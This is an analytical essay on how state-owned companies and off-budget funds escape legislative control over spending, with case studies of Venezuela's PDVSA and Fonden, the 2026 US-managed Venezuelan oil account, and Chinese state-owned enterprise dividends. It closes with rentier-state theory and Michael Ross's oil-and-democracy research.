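Venezuela nationalised its oil industry on 1 January 1976, taking over from Exxon, Shell, Gulf and other foreign companies. Most of the Venezuelan managers and engineers kept their jobs. The president appointed the board of the state oil company, PDVSA, but below the board the company promoted people by its own rules, which employees proudly called the meritocracy.

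Congress controlled PDVSA mainly through tax and did not vote on its budget. It took most of the company's profit, plus a royalty on each barrel whether or not that barrel made a profit. The nationalisation law let PDVSA keep 10% of its net export income for investment, so that it would not have to ask politicians for money. By 1982 the company had saved more than $5 billion, mostly abroad.

That September, with oil income falling and rich Venezuelans moving their money out of the country, the government of Luis Herrera Campins ordered PDVSA to hand its dollars to the central bank in exchange for bolívares. Five months later the government devalued the bolívar, and PDVSA's savings lost much of their value. The company's managers concluded that it was risky to keep cash where a government could take it.

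### Refineries as a place to keep money

In April 1983 PDVSA agreed to buy half of a German refining business from Veba Oel. According to Baena's *First phase policy implementation Veba Oel contract*, the company had come to see a government measure of the period as a limit on its freedom to decide. PDVSA then bought shares in refineries in Sweden and the United States, and by 1990 it owned all of Citgo, an American refiner with thousands of branded petrol stations. The expansion began under President Luis Herrera Campins, whose government had taken PDVSA's savings (Vallenilla 2025, *Política petrolera del gobierno del presidente Luis Herrera Campins*).

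An oil company can use a foreign refinery to hold profits that would otherwise be taxable at home. Suppose PDVSA could sell a barrel for $20 on the open market but sells it to its own refinery abroad for $18. Its profit in Venezuela falls by $2, and at an income tax rate of 67.7% the Venezuelan treasury loses about $1.35. The refinery's profit rises by $2, and that money is held in a country where the Venezuelan government cannot order a bank to hand it over. Critics accused PDVSA of doing this for years through long-term, discounted supply contracts.

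PDVSA went further in 1998 by setting up a finance company in the Cayman Islands, which sold bonds to investors and bought PDVSA's claims on its foreign customers. The customers then paid into accounts abroad, and that money went to the bondholders first.

Bernard Mommer, an oil economist who later became Chávez's deputy oil minister, calculated that the state received 71 cents of every dollar PDVSA earned in 1981 and 39 cents in 2000. PDVSA's 1990 export target was $10.8 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Venezuelan Government Actions Cloud PDVSA's Outlook*. On that income, the drop in the state's share would be about $3.5 billion a year.

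### The managers' defence

PDVSA's managers said the old tax was too high to sustain. Venezuela had taxed the company as if it sold its oil for up to 20% more than it did, and Congress itself agreed in 1993 to phase this out. The fields were ageing, so each barrel cost more to produce. Much of Venezuela's crude is heavy and sulphurous, and few refineries could process it, so it made sense for PDVSA to own some that could. Production also rose, from a 1990 target of 1.945 million barrels a day to more than 3 million in 1998.

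Costs probably explain much of the fall in the government's share, though it would be surprising if they explained all of it. When the oil price falls, costs use up more of each dollar, which reduces the share any government can take. Venezuelan oil sold for about $26 a barrel in 2000, not far below the $30 of 1981, but inflation had roughly halved what a dollar bought in the meantime. Outsiders could not tell how much of the fall was due to costs because, as at other national oil companies, only insiders knew the true costs.

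Politicians' one power over the company was to change its leaders. PDVSA's president, Andrés Sosa Pietri, resigned during a government reshuffle in the early 1990s, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Venezuelan political debate focuses on Pdvsa*. Around the same time, President Carlos Andrés Pérez wanted to sell half of Citgo, arguing that Americans might discriminate against an oil company wholly owned by a foreign state, but PDVSA kept Citgo. A new PDVSA president still depended on the same engineers and accountants, who generally agreed on what the company was for.

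### The strike and the dismissals

Chávez took office in 1999 promising to bring PDVSA under control. In November 2001 he issued a new oil law by decree, using powers that the legislature had temporarily given him. The law raised the normal royalty from one-sixth of the oil's value to 30% and cut income tax to 50%. This gave PDVSA's managers less influence over the treasury's income, because each extra dollar of costs they reported now reduced it by 50 cents instead of about 68.

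In early 2002 Chávez appointed a PDVSA board that the company's managers rejected, and in April he dismissed several of them by name on live television. A general strike followed, then a coup that removed him for two days. In December the managers joined a second national strike, hoping to force him out. Oil production fell from about 3 million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand at the worst point, and the economy shrank sharply. The strike failed to remove Chávez, and by the spring of 2003 he had dismissed about 18,000 people, nearly half of PDVSA's staff.

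From 2004 to 2014 Rafael Ramírez was both oil minister and president of PDVSA, so he supervised the company he ran. In 2004 PDVSA bought back most of the bonds it had sold through the Cayman company. It then stopped filing the annual accounts that US securities law had required, which had been one of the few detailed sources on its finances available to outsiders.

There is a democratic case for what Chávez did, since voters had elected him twice by then and the managers were unelected. He spent oil money on clinics and food shops in poor districts, and poverty fell steeply during the boom. But the constitution required the Assembly to approve spending, and he built a system that avoided that approval.

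### How the money left the budget

An off-budget fund holds public money and spends it outside the budget that the legislature approves. Chávez's largest was the National Development Fund, or Fonden, which he created in 2005. It received money from the central bank and PDVSA, the state oil company.

Until July 2005, PDVSA had to sell nearly all its dollars to the central bank for bolívares. A reform of the central bank's law that month let the company sell only the dollars it needed for its taxes and local costs, and send other dollars to Fonden. The reform also required the bank to give Fonden any reserves above an "adequate" level.

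The second channel let the government spend the same dollar twice. PDVSA sold a dollar to the central bank, which created bolívares to pay for it, and much of this money went into the government's budget as tax. The bank later gave the dollar to Fonden without payment. Fonden spent it, often abroad, while the bolívares stayed in circulation, no longer backed by the dollar. MercoPress' *Venezuela surplus development funds or magic accounting* (2009) reports that reserves stood at $43.05 billion at the end of 2008 and that the estimate of their ideal level was $30 billion. By that estimate, the bank had about $13 billion it could give away, just after the oil price had collapsed. A Caracas financial publication warned that the accounting hid the country's vulnerability.

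The government also based each year's budget on an oil price far below the real one. The Assembly debated and approved this small budget, and the rest of the money arrived during the year as unbudgeted revenue. Some of it reached the treasury, and the government asked the Assembly, where its allies held a majority, to approve extra spending a piece at a time. The constitution gives states and cities 15% to 20% of the ordinary revenue that the budget estimates, so a low estimate also reduced their initial share.

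From 2008, windfall levies sent much of the surplus oil revenue directly to Fonden, an off-budget fund. The April 2011 version of the levy applied when the oil price rose above the one assumed in the budget, so a low assumption increased the amount that bypassed the Assembly.

### The numbers for 2012

The 2012 budget assumed $50 a barrel, and Venezuelan oil sold for about $103 on average. The levy then worked like this on one barrel:

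| Part of the price | Levy rate | Paid to Fonden |
|---|---|---|
| $50 to $70 | 20% | $4.00 |
| $70 to $90 | 80% | $16.00 |
| $90 to $100 | 90% | $9.00 |
| $100 to $103 | 95% | $2.85 |
| Total | | $31.85 |

The oil price exceeded the budget's assumption by $53 a barrel, and Fonden therefore received about 60% of the difference. Every million barrels a day subject to the full levy brought it $11.7 billion over the year. If the budget had assumed $100, there would have been no 20% band, but the higher bands would still have applied. Most of the money escaped the Assembly's control because of the levy, and the low assumed price mainly made the official budget look modest.

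An AGI authority could use a simpler form of this method. It could forecast $20 billion of sales, have the legislature approve $20 billion of spending, sell $40 billion, and put the extra $20 billion in a fund that its director controls. A law that limits spending in dollars would prevent this only if the authority could not use the surplus until the legislature voted on it, as is the case with the Patent Office's excess fees.

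### Loans repaid in oil

The government also borrowed from China outside the normal budget. A joint fund began in 2007, according to CLIP's *El joropo del dragon*, a journalists' project based on official documents. China's state development bank lent money to a Venezuelan state bank, and PDVSA shipped oil to a Chinese state company, which paid for it through an account in China. The Chinese bank took its repayments from that account before Venezuela received the rest. CLIP says China invested $200 billion in Latin America over a decade, with just over a quarter going to Venezuela.

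Caracas Chronicles' *Missing the Point of Fonden* (2014), an opinion article on a site critical of the government, describes the Chinese fund as subject to special rules and oversight through the Chinese embassy, more invasive than the terms the International Monetary Fund used to impose. China had lent the money, wanted it back and could refuse the next loan. Fonden's spending never went to the Assembly, although Article 314 of the constitution bars spending that the budget law does not provide for.

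### What outsiders could find out

The government first gave an official account of Fonden's yearly spending in 2011, six years after the fund's creation, and only because Carlos Ramos, an opposition member of the Assembly, asked for it. The finance minister, Jorge Giordani, answered him in writing. Ramos then leaked the answer to a blogger, according to Caracas Chronicles' *How exactly do you misplace $29,342,391,393.66?* (2011).

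Caracas Chronicles' *Where does Fonden money go?* (2011) found that Giordani could itemise $40 billion of the $69 billion Fonden had assigned, which left $29 billion unexplained. Almost $16 billion of the itemised money had gone to the energy and oil ministry, including more than $6 billion for joint commissions with Cuba. A guest blogger in The Christian Science Monitor's *Is $29 billion missing from Hugo Chavez's Fonden development fund?* added up public figures from the central bank and PDVSA and reached a similar total of $69.8 billion paid in. He wrote that somebody might have stolen the missing money, but that the ministry might also have left projects off the list or kept poor records. He also wrote that Chávez and Giordani managed the fund "at will".

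Reuters put Fonden's total at close to $100 billion by 2012. By then the fund accounted for nearly a third of all investment in Venezuela, and it had received a quarter of the government's oil revenue the year before, as quoted in Caracas Chronicles' *Into Fonden's Heart of Darkness* (2012). In *Chavez's oil-fed fund obscures Venezuela money trail*, Ellsworth and Chinea describe visiting the site of a newsprint factory for which Fonden had set aside more than half a billion dollars. More than five years after Chávez first praised the project, they found a warehouse, some cleared land and two billboards with his picture.

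Venezuela also had smaller funds like Fonden, such as one for the dividends of nationalised companies, and most of them had no website and published no detailed accounts, according to Dunya News' *Venezuela president takes control of oil revenue*. Cardozo Uzcátegui (2026), in *La caja negra de la riqueza de Venezuela*, estimates that between 2005 and 2025 Venezuela lost $60 billion to $105 billion to illicit extraction through Fonden, the China fund and a state bank. The wide range suggests that the records are incomplete.

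The opposition won control of the Assembly in December 2015, which gave the Assembly a chance to investigate. In October 2016 one of its commissions reported that about $11 billion had gone missing from PDVSA under Ramírez, who denied wrongdoing. The Supreme Court, which consistently sided with the government, stopped the inquiry. That month the court also let Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, enact the 2017 budget without the Assembly. By then the executive had spent more than a decade getting much of its money without the legislature's approval.

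### What happened to the oil

By most independent estimates, PDVSA never returned to its output of the late 1990s. It produced about 2.4 million barrels a day in 2015, under 2 million in 2017 and around half a million in 2020. US sanctions made the last part of the decline much worse, especially after January 2019, when Washington blocked most of PDVSA's trade with the United States. But production was already falling before the first financial sanctions in August 2017.

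The company lost much of its technical knowledge in the dismissals, and the demands on its cash left less to spend on its oil fields. In some boom years PDVSA spent more on social programmes and Fonden than on investment in oil. Its financial debt rose from about $3 billion in 2006 to about $40 billion in 2012, when oil was selling for more than $100 a barrel. Parraga and Wallis (2011) report in *Pension scandal shakes up Venezuelan oil giant* that the company's pension fund lost nearly half a billion dollars in a fraud.

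PDVSA eventually needed subsidies. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Perspectiva historica sobre el declive de la economia venezolana* describes legal changes that let the central bank lend to PDVSA while the government used the company for spending outside the budget. Restuccia (2018), in *The Monetary and Fiscal History of Venezuela 1960–2016*, finds that the state needed so much more financing in recent decades because of transfers linked mostly to unprofitable public enterprises, not because of the central government's own deficits, so the budget did not show the main problem.

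| | PDVSA, 1976–2002 | PDVSA and the funds after 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the cash sit? | In its own accounts abroad until 1982, later partly in foreign subsidiaries | In PDVSA, in Fonden and similar funds, and in accounts in China |
| Who approves spending? | PDVSA's managers and board | The president and a few ministers |
| Who approves borrowing? | PDVSA's board, with the government as shareholder | The president and the oil minister |
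| Who appoints and removes the managers? | The president appoints the board; the company promotes its own staff | The president, in practice at every senior level |

The law on appointments hardly changed. Every Venezuelan president since 1976 could choose PDVSA's board, but until 2003 the staff below it could outlast a board they disliked. The staff's protection depended on the government needing them, and Chávez showed that a president willing to lose a large part of the output could do without them.

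### Who has held the oil money since January 2026

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Maduro and took him to New York to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president and has worked closely with Washington. On 9 January President Trump signed an executive order, *Safeguarding Venezuelan Oil Revenue* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, Venezuelan oil income held by the US Treasury remains Venezuela's property, but the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, decides how it may be used. The order also bars creditors from seizing the money.

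The first $500 million went through an account in Qatar. The administration moved the account to Citibank in New York in late January, according to Infobae's *EE. UU. captó 12 millardos de dólares de ingresos petroleros de Venezuela* (2026), a translated New York Times story. In *Держдеп США повідомив Голосу Америки*, from Voice of America's Ukrainian service, an official explained that Venezuela's central bank requests money for a particular purpose, the State Department checks the request against an agreed list of permitted and forbidden uses, and the Treasury pays.

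Between January and September the account took in $12.26 billion and paid out $12.11 billion. The State Department released these figures, compiled by the accounting firm KPMG, on 12 November. About $11.7 billion went to Venezuelan banks, which auctioned the dollars for bolívares. Another $133 million went directly to suppliers, including $8.7 million for vaccine debts and $5 million for a Miami law firm, according to *US returns over $12 billion in oil proceeds to Venezuela* (Lee and Goodman, 2026).

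So the US government controls when the dollars leave the account but knows much less about where they end up. KPMG did not identify the final buyers at the auctions, and it says it assists with the account but does not audit it. In April, the State Department had promised quarterly audits, according to Caracas Chronicles' *The Multi-Billion Dollar Black Box the US and Delcy Refuse to Open* (2026). Infobae reports that much of the money has gone to a small group of food and consumer companies, and that Chevron and a local producer, NABEP, sell at least some of their oil under other arrangements.

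Venezuela's legislature, the National Assembly, has mostly agreed to what the two governments decided. It backed the oil agreement with the United States in September (González 2026, *Parlamento respaldó convenio petrolero con EEUU*) and received the 2027 budget and borrowing bills in October (Eljuri 2026, *AN recibe el Proyecto de Ley de Presupuesto y Ley de Endeudamiento*). Its president, Jorge Rodríguez, who is Delcy Rodríguez's brother, denies that Washington controls the money and says the Venezuelan executive alone decides how to use oil income (Farnetano 2026, *Jorge Rodríguez*). If so, the Assembly has no say over that income. If Washington does control it, Rubio can refuse money for anything the Assembly approves.

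Production has grown since January, by 27% according to US officials quoted in Semafor's *Democrats want Venezuelan oil revenue details*. Delcy Rodríguez told the Assembly around the start of December that she hoped to reach 2 million barrels a day by 2030, according to Últimas Noticias' *Delcy Rodríguez*. PDVSA's target for 1990 was only slightly lower.

The US Congress has also had little control over the money. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Took Over Venezuela's Oil Industry*, Congress did not appropriate the $12 billion, and in April a State Department witness could not tell members how much remained in the accounts. Senators Chuck Schumer and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to have the Government Accountability Office audit the money, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Faces Scrutiny Over $13B in Venezuelan Oil Cash*. House Democrats wrote to three departments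 and got general answers, since a minority cannot compel replies.

The lawyer Scott Levy told Semafor (*Top House Democrat probes oil firms over Venezuela*, 2026) that US control over the spending raises serious questions under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, the US law on money that agencies receive, even if the funds are called Venezuela's. The administration says the United States is only looking after the money. A president could try the same argument for an AGI project run jointly with another country, by leaving the income in the partner's name while keeping control over how the partner spends it.

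Democrats won control of Congress in November, so from January 2027 their committees can demand documents. Taking the decision away from Rubio would be harder. Congress can vote to end the emergency that the order depends on, but the president can veto the resolution. Congress has a better chance with the State Department's budget, which needs an annual appropriation. It could attach a rider forbidding the department to approve payments until an auditor has traced where the dollars went after the auctions.

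## Profits kept by Chinese state-owned enterprises

In Venezuela, presidents gained control of the oil company's money and its managers at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. In China, only the rule about money changed. From 1994 to 2007, large state-owned enterprises, which are companies owned wholly or mostly by the state, kept nearly all their after-tax profit. The government then began to take a share and has raised it several times since. Throughout, the Chinese Communist Party has chosen the people who run the biggest of these companies. If keeping its own profits frees a company from political control, China's state-owned companies should have been freest just before 2007.

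In those years China also joined the World Trade Organization, closed thousands of weak state firms and sold shares in the strong ones abroad. But the party kept its power over appointments.

### Why the state stopped collecting profits

Before the reforms of the 1980s, state enterprises handed all their profits to the government, which paid for their investments and covered their losses. These profits were the largest source of budget revenue in 1978, according to the World Bank's *SOE Dividends* (2005). The system gave managers no reason to do well, since a factory that lost money could expect the same support as one that made a profit. The government therefore let enterprises keep part of their profits and pay bonuses out of them. Each enterprise then bargained over its share, and the state's income from the enterprises fell sharply.

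The 1994 tax reform ended the bargaining by letting every enterprise keep its profits after paying tax at a uniform rate. As owner, the state still had a right to the after-tax profits, but it decided not to collect them for an unspecified period. The World Bank could not establish exactly why. State firms were doing badly at the time, so there was little to collect, and setting a dividend for each firm would have restarted the bargaining.

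Li Rongrong, head of the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), said the firms had faced difficulties, "meaning we had to let them keep the profits for their own development" (China Daily, 2006). The government had set up SASAC in 2003 to act as owner of its non-financial companies. Li's excuse was weak by then, because the companies under SASAC had made 400 billion yuan of net profit in 2004, about $48 billion at the time, and paid the state no dividend.

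### From 10% to 35%

In 2007 the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered SASAC's companies to start paying part of their profits to the state. The money was to go into a new state capital budget, separate from the general budget that pays for schools and the army. The first full state capital budget followed in 2008. Zhang (2019), who helped write the World Bank's 2005 study, recalls in *The World Bank's Role in the Transformation of China's State Sector* a consensus that the initial rates of 5% and 10% were too low.

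In November 2013 the party leadership promised to raise the rate to 30% by 2020. The finance ministry raised rates by five percentage points in 2014, then left the main ones unchanged for more than a decade. *SOEs to share more after-tax profits with govt* (Wang, 2026) lists the current rates, which date from 2025.

| Type of company | 2007 | 2014 | Since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 10% | 25% | 35% |
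| Oil, power, telecoms, coal | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Steel, transport, electronics, trade, construction | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Defence firms and former state research institutes | 0% | 10% | 20% |

The central government sets the share of profits that companies it owns outright must pay to the state, and provinces and cities set their own rates. A few bodies that carry out government policy pay nothing.

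The slow rise suggests that the companies had some bargaining power over the finance ministry. They went thirteen years without paying, and the government then missed its own target by about five years. But when tax revenue fell short in 2025, the State Council approved the largest increase yet, partway through the year. The companies had kept their profits because the leadership let them, and no binding commitment, such as a bond covenant, protected the arrangement.

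### Where the dividends go

For years, most of the money went back to state companies. Under the 2007 order, the state capital budget was supposed to be linked to the general budget, but Zhang writes that the government did not do this at first. By 2016 it was transferring 55 billion yuan to the general budget, 21.6% of the state capital budget's revenue.

In 2025 the central and local governments together moved about 574 billion yuan, two-thirds of the total. The central figures come from the Ministry of Finance's annual budget report to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, *关于2025年中央和地方预算执行情况与2026年中央和地方预算草案的报告* (2026). The 2025 plan in this table is calculated from the percentages in that report.

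| Central state capital budget, billions of yuan | 2025 plan | 2025 result | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New income | 225 | 390 | 372 |
| Spending, mostly on state companies | 140 | 130 | 148 |
| Moved to the general budget | about 90 | 240 | 250 |
| Left over for the next year | 0 | 26 | 0 |

The central government's general revenue was about 300 billion yuan below plan in 2025, and the extra dividends filled roughly half the gap. Spending from the state capital budget fell by about a sixth from 2024, mainly because the government took back money it had put into investment funds and subtracted it from the spending total. In 2026 the ministry plans to spend more, chiefly on new capital for central companies. So the state takes dividends from some of its companies and invests part of the money in others.

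Shanghai does the same. The city had 10.47 billion yuan available in its state capital budget in 2025, according to the Shanghai Finance Bureau's *关于上海市2025年市级国资预算收支决算情况说明*. It spent 6.19 billion and put another 2.64 billion into social insurance. Of the 6.19 billion, 4.45 billion was for technology and went largely to city-owned companies investing in new industries.

Shanghai's draft state capital budget for 2026 covers 64 companies, but the city's Finance Bureau expects only 31 of them to pay profits to the government (*关于上海市2026年市级国有资本经营预算（草案）的说明*). The others are exempt for reasons such as past losses they have not yet made up.

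Central companies paid the state 375 billion yuan of their profits in 2025, and Wang reports that almost 100 billion of it came from tobacco. SASAC reported that the companies it supervises, which do not include the tobacco monopoly, earned 2.5 trillion yuan before tax that year. They paid the state a little over a tenth of that in dividends, even though the lowest ordinary rate is 20%.

### Subsidiaries, parent groups and the state

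Tax explains part of the difference, and the structure of the companies explains much of the rest. A typical large Chinese state company is a group made up of a parent, which the state owns entirely, and its subsidiaries, some of which have sold shares to the public. PetroChina, for example, is a listed subsidiary of China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC).

In 2005, PetroChina was paying out 31% of its earnings as dividends and the power company Huaneng 57%, but their parent groups kept the Chinese state's share instead of passing it on to the government.

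Suppose a subsidiary earns 100 yuan after tax, its parent owns 60% of it, and it pays out 40 yuan in dividends. Private shareholders get 16 yuan and the parent gets 24. Before 2007 the parent kept all 24. The state's rate applies to the parent's share of the subsidiary's profit, paid out or not, which here is 60 yuan. At 10% the parent owes the state 6 yuan and keeps 18 of its dividend. At 35% it owes 21 and keeps 3. Either way, the subsidiary keeps the 60 yuan it did not pay out.

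The recent increases therefore affect parent groups much more than their subsidiaries. A parent can recover the cash by telling its subsidiaries to pay larger dividends, but 40% of those dividends go to private shareholders.

In the 1990s many parent companies moved their best assets into the subsidiaries they planned to list, and kept the debts, pensions and failing businesses themselves. They used the subsidiaries' cash to pay for these, and sometimes to speculate on property. They also borrowed from the subsidiaries. The World Bank cited a 2002 survey of 71 listed companies, which found that the biggest shareholder had borrowed, on average, the equivalent of 46% of the company's equity. Most of these borrowers did not intend to repay the money in cash.

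An AGI authority could use the same structure to keep its income away from the legislature. If a law took 35% of the authority's own surplus but did not count its subsidiaries' profits, the authority could leave the money in the subsidiary that sold model access. China avoids this loophole by applying its rate to the whole group's profit.

### What the companies did with the money

The World Bank argued in 2005 that companies with plenty of cash and weak owners invest too much. Chinese companies' retained earnings were about 20% of national output, twice the share in the United States or France, and paid for more than half of their investment. A steel company that had profited from high prices would probably build another steelworks, even if the industry already had too many, whereas a bank or shareholder might have asked whether the money could earn more elsewhere. The World Bank also calculated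 that less than 5% of state companies' 2002 profits would have replaced all the fees that families paid for primary and junior secondary school.

The study explained why overinvestment was likely but did not measure it in Chinese companies. Its evidence that dividends help came mostly from American firms. A reply in China Daily (2006) argued that the World Bank's profit figures should be a third lower to allow for income tax, and that dividends would do little to curb investment if profits were not driving it. The second objection is a good one, because state companies could also borrow cheaply from state banks.

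Later studies found that state companies used capital badly. In *Das (Wasted) Kapital* (2007), David Dollar and Shang-Jin Wei used a survey of 12,400 firms in 120 Chinese cities to show that state firms earned significantly lower returns on capital than private or foreign ones from 2002 to 2004. They estimated that China could have grown as fast with 8% less capital if it had allocated capital better. The Unirule Institute, a Beijing think tank that favoured free markets, estimated in 2011 that state industrial firms' return on equity averaged about 8% from 2001 to 2009, but about −1.5% after subtracting subsidies and the benefit of cheap land and credit.

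Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song found in *Grasp the Large, Let Go of the Small* (2015) that state firms' overall productivity grew faster than private firms' between 1998 and 2007, almost exactly the years when state firms kept their profits. State firms' capital still produced less than private firms' capital did. Much of the improvement came from closing or reorganising bad firms, so it is weak evidence that keeping profits helped, but it is hard to argue from these results that the firms simply wasted the money.

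None of these studies separates the effect of retained profits from the effects of cheap loans and monopoly. The 2025 dividend increase may give better evidence. The consultancy Trivium China suggests in *Beijing's SOE cash grab is undermining 2026 investment growth* (2026) that higher dividends could take 2.3 percentage points off that year's investment growth in China. If it is right, retained profits did drive investment, though the World Bank would have welcomed some of the reduction.

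### Control through appointments

The party's Organisation Department, which manages the careers of senior officials, fills the top jobs at about fifty of the largest central groups. SASAC chooses the heads of most of the others.

In November 2004, when the telecoms groups were paying the state no dividends, the party moved Wang Jianzhou from China Unicom to run its larger rival, China Mobile, and moved China Mobile's Wang Xiaochu to China Telecom. According to Richard McGregor's *The Party* (2010), all three groups had subsidiaries listed in New York, and their outside shareholders had no part in the decision. Wang Jianzhou's success at Unicom had not made him independent, and he remained an official whom the party could send to compete against his old company.

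The heads of the largest groups hold the rank of vice-minister, and many hope for a higher post in government. Su Shulin ran Sinopec, the other big oil group, until 2011, when he became governor of Fujian province. An executive who wants such a post has good reason to build whatever the leadership wants, even if the finance ministry has no control over the company's money.

The party's control also extends below the chief executive. Each company has a party committee, which discusses major decisions before the board does, and the same person usually leads both. The party had companies write these arrangements into their charters in the 2010s. Venezuela's presidents before 2003 lacked this control over the oil company's staff below the board.

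Managers of Chinese state-owned enterprises gained considerable freedom from the finance ministry but very little from the party. They could choose a new refinery or a property deal without asking for a grant, but they could not refuse to be transferred or publicly oppose a policy. If an AGI project kept its income and the president could dismiss its director, the director would have much the same kind of freedom, though an American president has no party committee inside the project to watch the director.

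### The regulator, the auditors and the oil purge

SASAC combines the roles of owner and supervisor, and cities have their own SASACs. Shantou's commission appoints and removes company heads, sends supervisors into the companies and organises their profit payments, according to its *2026年汕头市人民政府国有资产监督管理委员会部门预算*. SASAC can also steer investment without taking money from companies. In January 2026 the central commission said it would push companies to form "AI+" industry groupings, and the companies will pay for much of that work themselves.

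SASAC is less effective at stopping companies from doing things. In March 2010 it ordered 78 central companies whose main business was not property to leave the property market, and many took years to comply. The heads of the largest groups held much the same rank as SASAC's own deputy directors and were chosen by the party's Organisation Department.

Government auditors often found problems afterwards. In 2017 the National Audit Office reported that 18 of the 20 central companies it examined had inflated their figures in recent years, by about 200 billion yuan of revenue and 20 billion yuan of profit. The inflated profit was under 2% of the total, but it shows that even the profit figures on which dividends are based can be wrong.

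The party can go much further than auditors when it decides to. In August 2013 its investigators detained four senior managers of CNPC or its subsidiaries. On 1 September the government announced an investigation of Jiang Jiemin, who had left the chairmanship of CNPC that spring to head SASAC. A court sentenced him to 16 years in prison in 2015 for crimes that included bribery and abuse of power. Zhou Yongkang, who had run CNPC in the 1990s and later sat on the party's top committee, received a life sentence the same year.

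The purge destroyed one of the strongest networks in Chinese business within about two years, and CNPC's income did not protect it. But before then the party had known little about the network's corruption, or had done little about it. It had promoted Jiang to supervise every large state company only months before it arrested him. Zhou was also a political rival of the new leader, Xi Jinping, and many observers think that was why the investigation went so far. The party's power over appointments made CNPC obey whoever led the party but did not prevent corruption in the company.

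### What the National People's Congress votes on

The World Bank said in 2005 that state companies' profits were public money and that nobody should be able to spend them without the approval of the National People's Congress. Since 2010 the government has submitted the central state capital budget to the Congress, which has almost 3,000 delegates, meets for about a week each March, and has never rejected a budget.

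The 2025 increase shows how little the Congress's approval restricts the government. The Congress had approved a budget with about 225 billion yuan of income from state capital, but the State Council then raised the rates and the finance ministry collected 390 billion. The ministry explained the increase to the full Congress in its March 2026 report, by which time it had already moved 240 billion yuan to the general budget. The consultancy Trivium China reported the increase under the headline *Beijing secretly raised SOE remittance in 2025* (2026). The Standing Committee, a smaller body that meets through the year, does get updates. In August 2026 the vice finance minister told it that central income from state capital had risen 84.8% in the first seven months of the year, to 122 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *China's State Capital Budget Revenue Jumps 40% as SOE Remittances Rise*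 (2026).

Most of the companies' money never goes before the Congress. SASAC's companies invested 5.1 trillion yuan in fixed assets in 2025, about forty times the spending under the central state capital budget.

| | Central companies, 1994–2007 | Central companies since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the cash sit? | In the groups and their subsidiaries | In the groups and their subsidiaries, after they pay the state up to 35% |
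| Who approves spending? | Managers, with state approval for large projects | Managers and party committees for retained profit; the Congress, formally, for the dividends |
| Who approves borrowing? | Managers and state banks, with state approval for bonds | Managers and state banks, with state approval for bonds |
| Who appoints and removes the managers? | The party, for the largest groups | The party, for the largest groups |

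## Governments that live on resource income instead of taxes

China's government still pays for most of its general budget with taxes, however much its companies keep. Some governments barely need taxes because they have income from oil or another resource. Political scientists have argued for half a century over whether such governments are less accountable to their citizens. If they are, a country whose whole government came to depend on AI income would have a larger problem than one agency that Congress cannot control.

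### Rentier states

In the early twentieth century, economists used "rentier state" for the European countries that lent money to governments elsewhere. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) traces the term's present meaning, a state that receives substantial rents from foreigners, to Hussein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on Iran. The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi later added that the rent must go directly to the state, and that only a few people produce it while everyone else helps to distribute or spend it. Kuwait fits this definition, but a coffee-exporting country does not, because coffee needs many workers and most of the money goes to private growers and traders.

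Beblawi (1987) uses "rent" as a neutral term for a price like any other, though he remarks that economists have long distrusted income that nobody worked for.

Giacomo Luciani, who edited *The Rentier State* with Beblawi, contrasted governments that hand out income from abroad with governments that must raise their own at home. A government that relies on taxes has a reason to build roads and schools, because its revenue grows when its citizens get richer. One that hands out oil money can grow while the rest of the economy stagnates.

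The theory holds that people who pay little tax demand little say in government, an idea scholars like to summarize as "no representation without taxation". Governments can also use oil money to buy support through public jobs and subsidies, and to pay for police and soldiers.

### How taxes might buy influence

The usual explanation of the link between tax and representation comes from Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*. They had the rise of European parliaments in mind. Their model, in plain steps, runs like this:

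1. A ruler wants revenue, and also wants to choose policy.
2. Some citizens can move or hide what they own if the tax is too high.
3. The ruler can get more out of those citizens by giving them policies they like.
4. The easier it is for them to leave, the better the terms they get.

Suppose a king wants a war. He can take £100 from a landowner, who cannot move his fields. A merchant would sail away rather than pay more than £40. But the merchant thinks the war will ruin trade, so he would pay £80 if the king dropped it. The king drops the war if it is worth less to him than the extra £40. In that case the merchant has gained some control over foreign policy, while the landowner has gained none despite paying more.

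If the king also has a silver mine that gives him all the money he can use, the extra £40 no longer tempts him and he fights his war. But this follows only if money matters less to him as he gets more of it. An ambitious king might want the £40 as badly as ever, in which case the mine would not change his decision. Rentier theory implicitly assumes that rulers tax less once they have another source of income.

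The bargain Bates and Lien describe is also narrower than democracy, because it gives particular parts of the private sector control over policy rather than giving everyone a vote. And taxation may not lead to bargaining at all. Ross quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the region had provoked revolts but no pressure for democracy.

### Does oil hinder democracy?

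Ross tested the theory on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored how democratic each state was from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and tested whether its fuel exports, as a share of economic output, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for income per person, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the state's earlier score and the year.

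Countries that exported more oil became less democratic. A country as dependent on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points on Ross's democracy scale. Metals and ores had a similar effect, while food and other farm exports did not, as expected from Beblawi's definition. Oil's effect was much weaker in richer countries. Ross imagines a country of 20 million people that starts to export $10 billion of oil a year. Within five years it loses 0.93 points if its income per head was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

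Ross also tested the link between taxes and democracy in 104 states. Governments that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic a year later, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. So low taxes may explain part of the pattern, but probably not most of it. The link also disappeared when Ross used a lag of two or three years instead of one. He infers that people react to a tax rise at once or not at all, which is hard to reconcile with a theory based on centuries of European history.

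The most serious problem is in a footnote to Ross's article, which reports that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time. The main result might therefore reflect lasting differences between countries that are unrelated to oil.

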